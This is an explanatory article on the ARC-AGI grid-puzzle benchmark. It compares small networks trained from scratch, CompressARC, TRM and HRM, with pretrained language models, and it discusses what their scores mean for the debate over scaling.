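# Can AI learn abstract reasoning from almost no data? Small networks, pretrained models and the case for scaling

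## The puzzles, the two ways of learning and the question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. He therefore gave every puzzle its own rule and left out anything that needs language or facts about the world. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the benchmark and runs yearly competitions on it.

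Most systems that do well on ARC-AGI start from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. A few small neural networks instead start from random numbers and train only on ARC puzzles, in the extreme case on a single puzzle. As of December 2026, the pretrained systems lead by a wide margin, but those trained from scratch have improved several-fold in a year on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Researchers disagree about how much the small networks' results matter for the view that better AI needs ever more data and computing power.

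### A puzzle and its score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very simple example in which every grid has two rows and two columns, and 0 stands for the background. Three demonstration pairs each show an input grid and its correct output. One input has colour 1 in the top-left corner, and its output has colour 1 in all four cells. The other two inputs have colours 4 and 6 in the bottom-left corner, and their outputs are all 4s and all 6s respectively. The test input has colour 8 in the bottom-right corner, and its output is not given. Most people will fill the grid with 8s.

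Memorising the demonstrations is little help even here. None of them contains colour 8 or has its coloured cell in the right-hand column. A solver that had stored the three pairs, or had settled on the rule "colour spreads from the left column", could not solve the puzzle.

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and a median of three demonstration pairs. The only prior knowledge they require is what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together, how to count a little, what symmetry is, and the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have these ideas before the age of four.

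The solver must choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell means no credit, even on a 30 by 30 grid. The standard measure, pass@2, allows two complete answers per test input and gives credit if either matches exactly. ARC Prize (2025) says it allows a second answer because some puzzles are ambiguous, sometimes deliberately, and the dataset may contain mistakes. Chollet's original rule allowed three tries, and the description in ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* code repository still gives three, so older scores and some human scores come from a slightly easier test.

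Scores also depend on which set of puzzles the solver faced. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy public training puzzles and 600 harder ones for evaluation:

- The public evaluation set has 400 puzzles, which anyone can download with the answers.
- The semi-private set has 100. ARC Prize sends them to commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the provider keeps no data. ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time.
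- The private set has another 100, which only a few trusted parties can access. Competition entries run on it without an internet connection.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and 120 in each of its three evaluation sets.

The public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 is easier than the hidden sets. Akyürek and colleagues' 2024 system solved 62.8% of the public set and 47.5% of the semi-private set. Comparing its public score with another system's semi-private score could therefore make two equally good systems look about 15 percentage points apart. The ARC-AGI-2 sets are much closer in difficulty. ARC Prize accepts a difference between public and semi-private scores of up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, compared with up to 10 on ARC-AGI-1.

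### The later versions

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder, partly to resist brute-force search. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to the first competition, in 2020, had together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by searching through huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. The designers removed puzzles that such searches had solved and wrote new ones in which several rules interact. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole of the same form. In another, rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, showing which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes.

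AI systems of the time scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 3% on ARC-AGI-2's. The winning entry of the 2024 competition fell from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Those scores are long out of date, but the size of the drop is a reason not to use an ARC-AGI-1 result to predict performance on ARC-AGI-2.

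*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a different kind of test, a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and can click on a cell, but gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The score for a level is based on the number of actions a good human beginner needed divided by the number the player needed, squared, so a system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. The games don't supply demonstration pairs with correct answers, which the small networks train on. The dispute about learning from little data has mostly been about the two earlier versions.

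### How well people do

People often quote human scores on ARC without naming the puzzle set or the population tested, and at least one score has been attributed to the wrong set. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. About ten people tried each puzzle. On the public evaluation set, the average score was 64.2% with three tries and 60.2% with two. A figure of 77% for the same set also appears in the literature, for instance in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which cites *H-ARC*. But that figure matches the *H-ARC* result for the easier training set, where the average was 76.2% and the upper estimate was 77.2%.

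The 64.2% average is uncertain because about a quarter of the participants in the evaluation half of the study left before finishing. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved it all. Two people who tested the original private set scored 97% and 98%, but nothing suggests that they were typical.

The headline human score on ARC-AGI-2 is 100% because of how the puzzles were selected. ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in person and kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two of them had solved it. When it launched the benchmark, it put the average participant's score at 60%. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* uses a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper to estimate an average of about 53% or lower on the semi-private set, since roughly 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The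 post also notes that participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle, which rewards skipping the hard ones, so a patient person might well do better. Still, a system that scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2 is roughly level with the average paid volunteer and far below the group's combined result.

### Weights, training and pretraining

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, in this case an input grid into an output grid. The result depends on adjustable numbers inside the network called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights. The network produces an answer, and a formula calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer was. The training program uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would have reduced the loss. It moves every weight a little that way and goes on to the next example, often many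 millions of times. Any rule the network comes to follow is spread over its weights rather than written in by a person.

Large-scale pretraining applies this procedure to internet-scale text or images before the model receives any ARC puzzles. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. Afterwards the developer usually freezes the weights. A frozen model receives an ARC puzzle as rows of digits and has to solve it with the weights it already has. Reasoning models such as o3 do better by first writing out long chains of intermediate steps, but this doesn't change the weights either.

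Test-time training does change the network's weights. The solver trains on the demonstration pairs of a new puzzle, answers the test input, and then restores the original weights before the next puzzle. Three pairs are far too few to train on, so designers create more by rotating or mirroring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way, or by swapping the colours consistently. The rule in the 2 by 2 example still holds if you turn the grids on their side and paint the 4s blue. There are eight ways to rotate or mirror a grid and 362,880 ways to reorder nine colours, so one puzzle can yield up to 2.9 million versions. These carry much less information than 2.9 million separate puzzles would, because they all express nearly the same rule.

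Test-time training mattered a great deal in 2024. Chollet and colleagues found no language model with frozen weights that scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-1 by predicting the output grid directly. The competition winner, which used test-time training, reached 53.5% on the private set. It also relied on heavy augmentation and a method for choosing among candidate answers, so test-time training accounts for only part of the difference.

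### How little data is little

Test-time training can start from a pretrained model or from a network with random weights. Starting from random weights is the strictest form of data-minimal learning, because the target puzzle is the only data. For example, CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu with 76,000 weights, trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle.

A looser standard allows a single network to train across ARC's own puzzles, of which there are roughly a thousand. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million weights, is trained this way. Unlike CompressARC, it can learn from other puzzles what ARC rules tend to be like.

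The loosest grade adds generated puzzles. Michael Hodel's Re-ARC is a collection of programs that produce unlimited new examples for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and another team released 400,000 new ARC-like puzzles. Whether training on such material still counts as learning from little data is debatable. A person has to understand a puzzle's rule to write a generator for it, so the network receives human knowledge through the generated examples. If a language model writes the puzzles, the network indirectly receives knowledge from that model's pretraining in the same way.

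The word "pretraining" has two meanings here. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call TRM a "zero-pretraining" method and group it with CompressARC. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) lists a pretraining run for the same TRM, with up to 130 million training samples and up to 21 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Both uses are defensible. Chollet and colleagues mean that TRM never trained on internet text, while the later paper uses the word for earlier training on ARC's own demonstrations, without Re-ARC. But Chollet and colleagues also write that in these methods all the important task-specific training happens at test time, which describes CompressARC much better than TRM, given TRM's earlier training. The safest terms are "large-scale pretraining" for training on internet text and "ARC pretraining" for training on ARC's demonstrations.

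### What is in dispute

The scaling paradigm is the view that the main way to make AI more capable is to put more data, parameters and computing power into general-purpose training. Its main evidence is a family of empirical formulas called scaling laws. A simple one is L = E + A/D^α, where L is the loss, D is the amount of training data, E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.1, ten times the data removes about a fifth of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what remains above E.

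A formula of this kind predicts loss on text that resembles the training text, not scores on puzzles. For years, ARC-AGI-1 looked like an exception to the general progress. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, scores on ARC improved little until late 2024, even though developers had scaled up base language models 50,000-fold. In March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large model without the long reasoning step, still scored only 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle through long reasoning or test-time training.

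Both o3 and the 2024 winner were built on pretrained models, so ARC Prize's usual account of this history as a defeat for scale seems too strong. Pretraining was apparently not enough for these puzzles, but we can't tell whether it was necessary, because hardly anyone had tried without it. The small networks use no pretraining, which is why their scores attract so much attention.

Testing whether low-data systems can match pretrained ones requires the same puzzles, the same number of attempts and some control over computing power, and published comparisons often lack at least one of these. Deciding what a match would show is harder. Suppose a network trained only on ARC puzzles matched the best language models on ARC-AGI-2. A critic of scaling could say that abstract reasoning evidently does not require training on internet data. A defender could answer that the network's designers had built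 in much of what it needed, for example that colours are interchangeable, and that the language model can also write software, which the network cannot. A clear loss for the small network would not end the argument either, because it might still solve a large share of the puzzles with a tiny fraction of the data, which would leave the contribution of the remaining data unexplained.

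## Learning from a single puzzle by compressing it

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University built CompressARC to see how far a network can get with no data except the puzzle it has to solve. The system trains a new network on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, reads off an answer and discards the network. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports that it solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for a system with so little data. Liao and Gu derived the method from the theory of data compression, and in a blog post about the work they present it as evidence that "lossless compression during inference time is sufficient to produce intelligent behavior", where inference time means the time spent solving the puzzle. It is not clear that compression explains the score, because the network also contains a good deal of hand-built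 knowledge about ARC.

### The shortest program that prints the puzzle

In code golf, programmers try to write the shortest program that produces a given output. Liao and Gu treat ARC as a code-golf problem. The program takes no input and has to print every grid of the puzzle. It must reproduce the known grids exactly but may print anything for the missing one.

The 2 by 2 puzzle in ARC Prize's guide, in which one coloured cell spreads to the whole grid, shows why compression might produce the right answer. Its seven known grids have 28 cells. There are ten colours, so a program that stores every cell separately needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per cell, or 93 bits in all. It needs another 13 bits for the missing grid, and the correct answer of four 8s takes as many bits as any other.

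A shorter program stores one colour and one corner for each of the four pairs. With nine colours and four corners, that takes about 5.2 bits per pair, or 21 bits in total. The program also needs an instruction, stored only once, to fill each output grid with its pair's colour. The same instruction prints the missing grid as four 8s without making the program longer. To print four 3s there, the program would need an extra clause making an exception for the last pair, which would lengthen it.

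This reasoning is an application of the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978. According to the principle, the best hypothesis H about some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number of bits it takes to state the data with the hypothesis in hand. A vague hypothesis is short but leaves most of the data to spell out. A hypothesis that lists every cell leaves nothing to spell out but is as long as the data.

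One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. "Fill the grid" might be a single command in one language and ten lines in another. Liao and Gu address this with a standard argument from information theory. Suppose a practical compression scheme works well on ARC puzzles and has a decompression program f. A universal compressor, which searches for the shortest combination of program and input, can always use f as its program. Its output is therefore at most len(f) bits longer than that scheme's, even if nobody knows the scheme in advance. Liao and Gu add that f should be short, since a human engineer could write it.

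A fixed overhead of len(f) bits hardly matters for a very large file, but a single ARC puzzle is tiny. Three demonstration pairs and a test input, with every grid 10 by 10, contain 700 known cells, or 2,325 bits if stored raw. A decompression program of only one kilobyte is more than three times as long. Liao and Gu's formal version spreads the overhead over the whole dataset, because the program defines its network once and uses it for every puzzle. That makes the accounting sound, but it also means that the choice of network can decide which answer has the shortest encoding for any one puzzle. In CompressARC, the network's architecture, which people designed, serves as the programming language.

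### Replacing the search with gradient descent

Nobody can search for the shortest program directly. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can detect all of them.

Liao and Gu therefore fix nearly the whole program in advance. Their template draws a set of random numbers, z, and feeds it into a neural network with weights θ. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, and the program samples the colours from these probabilities. Only three things differ from puzzle to puzzle: the numbers in z, the weights, and the corrections that make the known grids exactly right.

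The weights and the distribution from which z comes can change by tiny amounts, unlike the text of a program, so gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains ordinary networks, can search for a shorter description. But CompressARC searches only descriptions that its own network can use, so it may still be unable to find a rule that takes one line in Python.

### Counting the bits

A program can store a random draw by storing its seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. If z can be any ordinary draw, any seed will do, so the program can use a very short one. But finding a seed that gives z particular values means searching through many seeds, and the one that works is a longer number.

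Ordinary draws here come from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. CompressARC learns a separate bell curve for each number in z, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how costly it is to imitate that curve with draws from the standard one:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For a number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, this gives ½ (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81 nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so the number takes 5.5 bits to encode. This connects to seeds because e^3.81 is about 45, so it takes on the order of 45 standard draws to get one that could pass for a draw from the narrow curve. Writing down which draw to use takes about 5.5 bits. Liao and Gu prove a bound of this kind, with an additional constant that does not depend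 on the puzzle.

Of the 5.5 bits, about 2.9 come from moving the mean away from 0 and 2.6 from precision. If the network still works with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total falls to 3.3 bits. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 takes 0 bits, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the puzzle.

The second part of the loss, the cross-entropy, is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output. If the network gives the right colour of a cell a probability of p, the correction takes −log₂ p bits. This is 3.32 bits at p = 0.1, as much as storing the cell raw, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. A network that was 99% sure of the right colour in each of the 700 known cells would need about 10 bits of corrections instead of 2,325 bits of raw data. The missing grid has no known colours to compare with, so it adds nothing to the loss.

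The sum of KL divergence and cross-entropy is also the standard loss of a variational autoencoder, a type of network that developers often use to generate images. Liao and Gu instead derive it as an estimate of program length.

This estimate is incomplete because it should also count the weights. Liao and Gu's derivation includes them through a penalty on the sum of their squares, known as regularisation. They leave the penalty out of their actual system, a choice they call "somewhat reckless". Chollet and colleagues describe the method as a variational autoencoder loss "with decoder regularization", which fits the derivation but not the system that scored 20%.

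The loss leaves out CompressARC's 76,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits each, they take up 2.4 million bits, roughly a thousand times as much as the 700 known cells, which the loss does count. A good code could probably store the weights in far less space, since few need that much precision, but the network can still keep information about the puzzle in them without increasing the loss. Liao and Gu acknowledge that this leaves room for memorisation, and they think they saw it happen. On a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, one of the larger parts of z lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000 while the answer stayed the same. They believe the network had memorised the information instead.

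Liao and Gu also multiply the cross-entropy by ten because this worked better, so one bit of error counts as much as ten bits in z. CompressARC doesn't produce a compressed file. Finding the right seeds would take time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so the system draws z directly from the learned bell curves and adds the estimated seed length to the loss. These choices don't make it worse at solving puzzles, but they mean that training minimises a loss inspired by compression theory, which could be quite different from the length of an actual program.

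### What happens during training

The procedure for one puzzle is short:

1. CompressARC gives the network random weights and sets a starting mean and standard deviation for each number in z.
2. It draws z, and the network computes colour probabilities for all the grids, including the missing one.
3. It adds up the KL divergence of z and the weighted cross-entropy on the known grids.
4. It adjusts the weights, means and standard deviations slightly to reduce this sum.
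5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made 2,000 adjustments, and keeps a record of the answer grids that come up.

The network has to generate both the input and output grids from z, whereas most ARC solvers are given the input grids. The test input therefore contributes to the training alongside the demonstration pairs. The blog post *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* calls this CompressARC's main advantage over other solvers, and argues for compressing the grids of many puzzles jointly.

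According to Liao and Gu, z contains enough information to reproduce the known grids after about 20 steps, and the remaining steps make it more concise. They picture this roughly as follows. Suppose z stores the position of a line twice. The KL term pushes the bell curve of each number to widen, which makes the number noisier. When one copy becomes too noisy to use, the network can learn to work out the position from the other. The first copy can then turn into pure noise and stop adding to the KL term. This continues until no piece of information in z can be reconstructed from the rest.

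CompressARC chooses its final answers by vote. Since z is random, the network produces a slightly different answer grid at each step, often with a few wrong cells. CompressARC counts how often each complete grid occurs, both among these samples and among running averages of the network's output. It gives almost no weight to answers from the first 150 steps, and less weight to uncertain answers than to confident ones. It submits the two grids with the most votes as its two permitted guesses.

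### A network built for ARC

Most ARC solvers train on recoloured and rotated copies of the puzzles to learn that these changes leave the rule intact. Liao and Gu built this into the network by making it equivariant. If you swap two colours in z, the same two colours swap in the output, whatever the weights are. The same holds for reordering the pairs and for rotations and flips.

The network therefore treats all colours and directions alike unless z distinguishes between them, which takes extra bits. In an ideal code, singling out one of eight directions takes 3 bits. A rule that treats every colour the same way thus needs fewer bits than a rule with a special case for red, and it has a lower loss unless the grids require the special case.

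The network stores its information in 18 tables. Each table covers a different combination of five things: the pair, the colour, the direction, the row and the column. For example, one has an entry for every combination of colour and direction, and another has an entry for each row of each pair. The layers of the network move information between the tables. They can average a large table over its rows to get a smaller one, or copy a small table along the rows to fill a larger one. The block of layers appears four times in a row.

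Two of the operations are very specific to grids. One shifts a table by a single cell in each of eight directions, which makes it easy to tell which cells are adjacent. The other is a cumulative maximum, which replaces each value along a line with the largest value up to that point. It turns 0 0 5 0 0 into 0 0 5 5 5, so a single marked cell can produce a ray that runs to the edge of the grid. Neither operation has weights of its own, so training determines only what goes into them and how the network uses the result.

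The program also contains knowledge about ARC outside the network. Before training, it checks whether every output is the same size as its input, or whether all outputs are the same size. If either is true, it fixes the size of the answer accordingly. It also excludes colours that don't appear in the puzzle, because they almost never appear in ARC answers, and it treats black separately as the usual background.

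### A puzzle about coloured boxes

Liao and Gu examined in detail how CompressARC solves a training puzzle they call "Color the Boxes". Light blue lines divide each input grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the corner boxes are black, and the colour of each side box depends on which side it is on.

After 50 steps, the network put the light blue lines in the right places in the answer grid and gave nearly all the other cells the same average colour. By step 200, it produced blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, with black in the corners. At step 350, the side boxes had the right colours, but the edges were untidy and the middle was usually still wrong. By step 1,500, it rarely made a mistake.

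By the end, the loss had removed whatever information the network could do without, and only four of the 18 tables in z still contained any. One marked the rows in which the light blue lines lay and another marked the columns. The third linked four colours to four directions, and the fourth set magenta and light blue apart from the other colours. These tables are easy to interpret and close to how a person might write down the rule and the layout of the grids, which is probably the best evidence that the pressure to compress is useful.

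The result still depended on luck, because in some repetitions of the experiment one of the four necessary tables lost all its information early on, and the network then typically failed to find the answer. Liao and Gu never saw such a table recover. They tried to prevent the loss by keeping the information in each table above a minimum for a while, but they don't think the network learns fast enough for this to help.

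The designers had also included a table for colours and directions, so the network had to discover which colours went with which sides, but not that colour and direction might be worth relating.

### Scores and failures

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 34.75% of the 400 public training puzzles and 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. On the evaluation puzzles, the score was 1.25% after 100 steps, 15% after 500 and 19.25% after 1,000. It reached 21.5% at 1,500 steps, then fell back to 20% at 2,000. That drop is six puzzles and could easily be noise, but the lack of improvement suggests that compressing for longer would not have helped much.

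CompressARC often generated the correct grid but did not select it in the vote. With 1,000 guesses instead of two, its score on the evaluation puzzles would have been 33.75%. ARC Prize (2025) reports that it scored about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

Liao and Gu observed that the system can fill in missing parts of a pattern, crop a grid, connect dots with straight or diagonal lines, recognise cells of the same colour, find neighbouring cells, move things a short distance and give each pair its own colour. They believe these abilities come from particular layers that they designed for this purpose.

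Their list of failures is at least as informative:

- It can't count.
- It can't repeat an operation many times in a row.
- It can't tell whether the parts of a shape connect.
- It can't simulate something that moves towards a goal.
- It can't handle rules that swap one colour for another according to a fixed list of pairs.
- It can't rotate, mirror, enlarge or duplicate a shape, or move it a long way.

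No layer in CompressARC rotates a single shape inside a grid. The network's built-in rotation symmetry only guarantees that it handles a puzzle and a rotated copy of the puzzle in the same way. In another puzzle, where the solver must continue a pattern from the edge of the grid to the middle, CompressARC got the first few cells right and then guessed, probably because one-cell shifts and four rounds of layers don't reach far enough.

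Liao and Gu tried to fix the trouble with copying by adding another layer, a variant of the convolutions that image networks use. It worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on ARC's training puzzles, and they dropped it. Their decision to look for a fix in the architecture matters for a claim about compression, because if compression accounted for nearly all of the network's success, the network should usually be able to make up for a missing operation by training longer.

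### How much compression contributes

Liao and Gu describe CompressARC as using no training data except the target puzzle, which is true of its weights. But the 400 training puzzles influenced its design, because Liao and Gu looked at them and decided which operations a solver would need. They openly say they used the training puzzles to engineer the network's built-in tendencies, and they call the architecture "heavily engineered".

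The drop from 34.75% on the training puzzles to 20% on the evaluation puzzles may mean that the design is too closely tailored to the training puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the evaluation puzzles are harder for everyone. People lost a smaller share of their score in LeGris and colleagues' study, but weak solvers usually lose a larger share than strong ones when puzzles get harder.

To show how unusual the result is, Liao and Gu compare CompressARC with a U-Net, a standard network that turns one image into another. They trained it from scratch on each puzzle's demonstration pairs for 10,000 steps and took the two most frequent answers from the second half of training. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%). With random rotations and similar augmentation, its score on the training puzzles fell from 2.5% to 1%.

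The comparison shows that an off-the-shelf network trained in a simple way solves almost no puzzles when it learns from one at a time. It doesn't show that compression makes the difference, because the U-Net lacks both the compression loss and the special architecture. The U-Net also scored zero by default on every puzzle whose output differs in size from the input, and it wasn't trained on the test input. Liao and Gu don't publish two ablations, experiments that change one component and leave the rest alone, that would help separate these effects. One would train CompressARC's own network without the KL term to measure what the pressure to compress adds. The other would replace the symmetric network with an ordinary one to measure what the design adds.

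Later work by other groups provides an indirect test. VARC, an 18-million-weight network of a type used for image recognition, treats an ARC puzzle as an image to transform, and its loss has no term for description length. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) mainly concerns a version first trained on other puzzles, but it also reports a score of 26.4% for VARC when it starts from random weights and trains only on the target puzzle. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained VARC and the recursive network TRM in this way, showing them each demonstration pair up to about 100,000 times, counting augmented versions. VARC's best score was 35.5% and TRM's was 19.6%.

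| Trained on the target puzzle alone | Compression loss | Source of the colour and rotation symmetries | Public evaluation set, ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | None | 0.75% |
| TRM, best setting | No | Augmentation | 19.6% |
| CompressARC | Yes | Architecture | 20% |
| VARC, original setting | No | Augmentation | 26.4% |
| VARC, best setting | No | Augmentation | 35.5% |

So a network can match or clearly beat CompressARC on the same data without being trained to compress. This doesn't refute the claim that compression is sufficient, but it makes compression look less special. It also weakens the U-Net comparison, which on its own might suggest that ordinary training can't work with a single puzzle.

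VARC's success doesn't show that a network can do without knowledge about ARC, either, because its designers supplied much of the same knowledge by other means. For each puzzle they made 50 additional versions by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, and they also enlarged the grids and moved them around on a larger canvas. All the systems in the table that reach about 20% include the symmetries of ARC in some form. The U-Net does not, but its failed trial with augmentation suggests that symmetries are of little use without a suitable network and training procedure. VARC is also more than 200 times as large as CompressARC, so a compression loss could still help a very small network get good results, though nobody has tested that separately.

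More direct evidence about symmetry comes from a network that trains on many puzzles. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version of TRM in which the colours are interchangeable by design. With the other settings held fixed, adding this symmetry raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 32.3% to 45.3%. The original TRM, with its own settings and more weights, scored 44.6%, about the same as the symmetric version. Still, a 13-point gain from one built-in symmetry makes it likely that a substantial part of CompressARC's score comes from the several symmetries built into it.

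Compression seems to select a rule from among those that the architecture can express with short descriptions. The architecture does not contain the rule of any puzzle. For example, nothing in it links blue to one side of a grid and red to another. Liao and Gu also report using only the training puzzles to design it, so the 80 evaluation puzzles that CompressARC solved are a fair test of learning from a few grids. But the result gives little support to the stronger claim that compression is enough by itself. If the network had no tables for direction and no cumulative maximum, different answers would have had the shortest descriptions, even if description length were minimised just as faithfully.

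## Small networks that revise their answer repeatedly

CompressARC trains a new network for each puzzle and discards it afterwards. A more successful group of systems trains one small network on nearly a thousand puzzles together and has it revise its answer many times before submitting it. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from June 2025, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from October 2025. With a network of 7 million weights, TRM solved about 45% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, a higher score than several large language models achieved at the time. It won ARC Prize's first prize for papers that year. Tests by other researchers have since shown that the repeated revision matters, but mostly during training.

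### From HRM to TRM

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, took the idea for HRM from the brain, where some processes run faster than others. HRM has two small networks, with 27 million weights in total. The fast one works out details, and after every few of its steps, the slow one updates the overall plan.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) puts the training data at "just 1000 examples", which is roughly the number of puzzles. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 960 puzzles with 3,988 pairs of input and output grids. Augmentation turns these into about 3.6 million training examples. The puzzles are the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Because the evaluation puzzles are included, HRM trains on the demonstration pairs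 of the puzzles it is tested on, though never on the hidden answers. Researchers call this transductive training.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal thought that HRM was needlessly complicated and that the biological arguments made it hard to see why it worked. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced TRM, which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network and keeps nearly everything about the data the same.

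### How TRM works on an answer

TRM works with three tables of numbers, each of which has 512 numbers for every cell of a 30 by 30 canvas:

- The question, x, encodes the input grid and stays the same throughout.
- The current answer, y, encodes a complete output grid. A simple output layer can translate it into colours at any time.
- The latent state, z, is working memory. It doesn't correspond to a grid, and Jolicoeur-Martineau compares it to the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out.

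One round of work on the answer goes as follows:

1. The network reads x, y and z and computes a new z. It does this six times in a row.
2. The network reads y and z, without x, and computes a new y.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 twice more.
4. The output layer translates y into a grid. During training, the program compares this grid with the correct one and adjusts the weights.

Step 1 is z ← f(x + y + z) and step 2 is y ← f(y + z), where f is the network. Both steps use the same f, which can distinguish them because only step 1 includes x.

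The next round starts with the y and z from the previous round, and there are up to 16 rounds. In this technique, called deep supervision, the program computes a loss after each round, so the network learns to improve whatever unfinished answer it receives.

TRM does a lot of computation for such a small network. Each repetition of steps 1 and 2 uses the network seven times, a round has three repetitions, and the network has two layers, which gives 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 layer passes per round and 672 over 16 rounds. HRM's two networks have four layers each but loop less often, for a total of 384. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, point out that the trained TRM that ARC Prize verified updates z four times per repetition instead of six, which reduces the count to 30 per round and 480 in total.

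Tracing the effect of every weight through hundreds of layer passes would take too much memory. TRM's training therefore computes gradients only through the last of the three repetitions in a round, which consists of 14 layer passes. The two earlier repetitions only provide a better starting point for the last one.

The network has a second output that estimates whether its current answer is completely correct. In training, the program moves on to another example as soon as this output indicates a correct answer, so it doesn't run all 16 rounds on an example the network has already solved. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM did significantly worse on new puzzles without this halting rule. At test time, TRM always runs all 16 rounds.

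Finally, TRM answers about 1,000 augmented versions of each test input. The program undoes the rotation and recolouring of each answer and counts how often each grid occurs. It submits the two most common grids as its two guesses.

### How TRM knows the rule

In the 2 by 2 puzzle from ARC Prize's guide, one coloured cell spreads to the whole grid. A language model would receive the three demonstration pairs and the test input, but TRM receives only the test input, a grid with colour 8 in one corner. From that grid alone, there is no way to tell whether the rule is to spread the colour, mirror the grid or recolour it.

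TRM gets the rule from a puzzle identifier. Each augmented version of each puzzle has its own list of 512 numbers, which enters the network with the grid. While TRM trains on the demonstration pairs, gradient descent adjusts both this list and the shared weights until together they produce the right outputs. The network later receives the test input with the same list.

When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers in ARC Prize's copy of TRM with either a neutral one or random wrong ones, the score fell from 40% to 0% in both cases. They suggest that an identifier works as a key that retrieves a stored program, which the shared network then runs, but did not look inside the network to check. The result isn't damning, because a wrong identifier removes everything TRM learned from the demonstrations, and a person who saw only the test input would do no better.

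The identifiers make TRM and HRM awkward to use, because neither can attempt a new puzzle without further training. ARC Prize's August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that training and testing HRM on 100 semi-private puzzles took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried showing the network the demonstration pairs directly. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on ARC's small collection.

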